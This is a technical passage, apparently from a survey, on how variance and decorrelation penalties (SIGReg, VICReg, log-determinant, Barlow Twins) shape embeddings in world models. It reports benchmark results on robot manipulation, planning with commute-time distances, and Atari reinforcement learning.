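LeWorldModel applies SIGReg to $z_t$, which pushes the total variance in each direction towards 1. The average and the deviation share this total, and variance in the deviation tends to make prediction harder. In a simulated version of the loss, Liu and colleagues found the minimum where the average had a variance of about 0.6 and the deviation had a variance of about 0.2. Their simulation counts all the deviation as prediction error, so it overstates the error from movements that the actions explain. Even so, the deviation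 accounted for less than about a quarter of the variance in trained LeWorldModels.

The new method applies SIGReg to $r_t$ only and needs no inverse-dynamics term. An encoder that copies the background has $r_t = 0$ everywhere, which SIGReg penalises heavily. Filling $r_t$ with flicker would satisfy SIGReg but raise the prediction error. The average can have any variance, and in the trained models it accounted for 47% to 67% of the total.

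Liu and colleagues tested the representations on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. They froze each encoder and trained a policy on its features to imitate demonstrations, so the results measure the quality of the features and not planning with the world model. The table gives success on the ten longest tasks:

| Data for the world model | SIGReg on the whole embedding | SIGReg on the deviation |
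|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 26.1% | 50.1% |
| Ten tasks together | 44.7% | 63.6% |
| All 40 tasks together | 52.0% | 62.3% |

More varied data helped the original method, but a gap of ten points remained. Across all four groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate with 40-task training rose from 72.6% to 85.4%. Linear probes also recovered the gripper's position and speed more accurately from the new features. LIBERO does not have a new background in every episode, so it is unclear whether this method could replace inverse dynamics on recordings such as DROID.

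### When the embedding recovers the true state

Under more favourable conditions, these penalties recover the hidden state of the world almost perfectly. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, considered a world with $N$ independent Gaussian factors, such as positions or angles. An unknown function turns the factors $u$ into images, and the two views come from successive states:

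$$u' = \rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is new Gaussian noise. They proved that LeJEPA's best $N$-dimensional embedding is a rotation or reflection of $u$. Distances between embeddings then equal distances between true states, so a planner that depends only on such distances chooses the same actions as one with access to the true state.

Non-linear features are less correlated between views. A linear function of a factor has a correlation of $\rho$ between the two views, a suitably chosen quadratic one $\rho^2$, and a cubic one $\rho^3$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. With the variances fixed, a higher correlation means a smaller distance between views, so the linear functions minimize that distance.

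This argument requires only that the embedding's covariance is the identity, which is also VICReg's ideal. In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, VICReg and SIGReg both recovered more than 99.9% of the factors' variation. With 4,096 factors and a batch size of 256, both recovered only about 66%. Raising the batch size to 1,024 restored SIGReg to 99.9%, so the drop came from the batch estimates.

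However, all the factors must change at the same rate. Suppose a slow factor has a correlation of 0.99 between views and a fast one has a correlation of 0.9. Since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, ten uncorrelated functions of the slow factor agree better between views than any function of the fast one. If only the covariance is constrained, the best ten-dimensional embedding would describe only the slow factor. The number of such functions grows without limit as the slow factor approaches a fixed background. This may explain how three colour values could dominate the 192-dimensional embedding in the experiment of Bui and colleagues. SIGReg should in principle reject such functions because their joint distribution is not Gaussian, but its random projections detect this kind of dependence poorly in wide embeddings.

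Klindt and colleagues also proved that in a broader class of worlds with independent factors and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the factors are Gaussian.

### Distances that respect walls

An accurate map of positions may still mislead a planner, because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close together even when the route between them is long. In *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning*, Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026) therefore want distances to reflect the *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back.

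For a graph of states, the right features are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian, as in the spectral analysis of VICReg, but with specific variances. A feature with correlation $\rho$ between successive states must have a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Slow features, such as which room the agent is in, therefore count for more in the distance.

An exact orthonormality constraint gives all features the same variance. VICReg's variance and covariance terms relax this constraint. In theory they give the same directions, but the hinge sets each feature's standard deviation to $w/(2(1-\rho))$, with a maximum of 1, as the one-feature calculation in the section on VICReg shows. If two features have $1-\rho$ equal to 0.01 and 0.04, the standard deviation of the slower one should be twice that of the faster one to represent commute times. With a hinge weight $w$ of 0.08 or more,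 the two standard deviations are equal, and with a weight of 0.02 their ratio is four.

Hauri and colleagues instead use the log-determinant of the covariance. For one feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is proportional to

$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2 - \gamma\log\sigma^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma^2 = \gamma/(2(1-\rho))$, exactly the scaling required. Their proof assumes deterministic and reversible movement, and a predictor that has reached its optimum. The model, CTWM, also predicts the change in the embedding rather than the next embedding itself.

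On a small graph with known commute times, squared distances in CTWM's embedding explained 96% of the variation in commute times. The figure was 85% for VICReg, 58% for an exact orthonormality constraint and 38% for LeWorldModel. VICReg's relaxed constraint is wrong in theory, but its distances tracked commute times much more closely than those of the two alternatives that push harder towards equal variances.

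The picture is similar for planning from images. PLDM, a later world model by Sobal and others, combines VICReg-style penalties with inverse dynamics:

| Task | Random actions | PLDM | LeWorldModel | CTWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 13.0% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Moving a cube | 45.2% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 90.7% |
| Walking between two rooms | 24.3% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 100% |
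| Pushing a T-shaped block | 4.3% | 78.0% | 91.5% | 89.3% |

PLDM's figures come from the paper that introduced LeWorldModel, while Hauri and colleagues ran the other models themselves. PLDM shows that decorrelation penalties can support useful planning, although inverse dynamics may have contributed. When the goal was 100 steps away instead of 25, LeWorldModel's success rate in the two rooms fell to 17%, while CTWM's stayed above 97%.

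The regulariser accounts for only part of CTWM's lead. Replacing SIGReg with the log-determinant raised average success across these four tasks from 82.1% to 86.4%, and predicting changes as well raised it to 91.6%.

### Decorrelation while the agent learns

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *BarlowRL* (Cagatan and Akgun, 2023) added the Barlow Twins loss to Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), an existing agent that estimates the future reward of each action. The two views are random crops of the same short stack of game frames, and one view passes through a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder learns from both the reward estimates and the Barlow Twins loss, on the same batches.

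They tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent gets only about two hours of play per game. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1:

| Agent | Added objective | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | None | 0.350 | 0.189 |
| CURL | Contrastive | 0.261 | 0.092 |
| BarlowRL | Barlow Twins | 0.378 | 0.296 |
| SPR | Predicting future embeddings | 0.616 | 0.396 |

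BarlowRL scored higher than DER in 18 of the 26 games and higher than CURL in 21, but in the chase game Road Runner it scored 2,955 points against DER's 11,843. Cagatan and Akgun suggest that the few negatives in CURL's small batches hurt its performance. They attribute BarlowRL's success to avoiding dimensional collapse, but game scores alone cannot confirm that explanation. SPR, whose prediction loss resembles BYOL's, did even better without any decorrelation penalty.

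An agent's policy also determines which states it sees, and therefore the data used to compute the batch statistics. As the agent improves, it may stop visiting some states, and features that were uncorrelated under random play can become correlated. The BarlowRL scores do not separate this effect from the others.

Klindt and colleagues measured a related effect with LeJEPA on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in their theory, with $\rho = 0.99$, a linear read-out of the embedding recovered 95% of the variation in the angles. When they used recordings from a trained policy, with views one frame apart, it recovered 71% for one joint and nothing for the other, which changed slightly faster. With views eight frames apart, it recovered 80% and 78%. At longer gaps the faster joint was easier to recover, so differences in speed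 cannot fully explain the result. The recorded angles were also far from Gaussian, because the policy keeps the arm in a small part of its range.

This experiment used SIGReg and a fixed set of recordings, so it does not show how a decorrelation loss behaves while the policy is still changing. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk, but an agent that learns from reward explores less like this as it improves.
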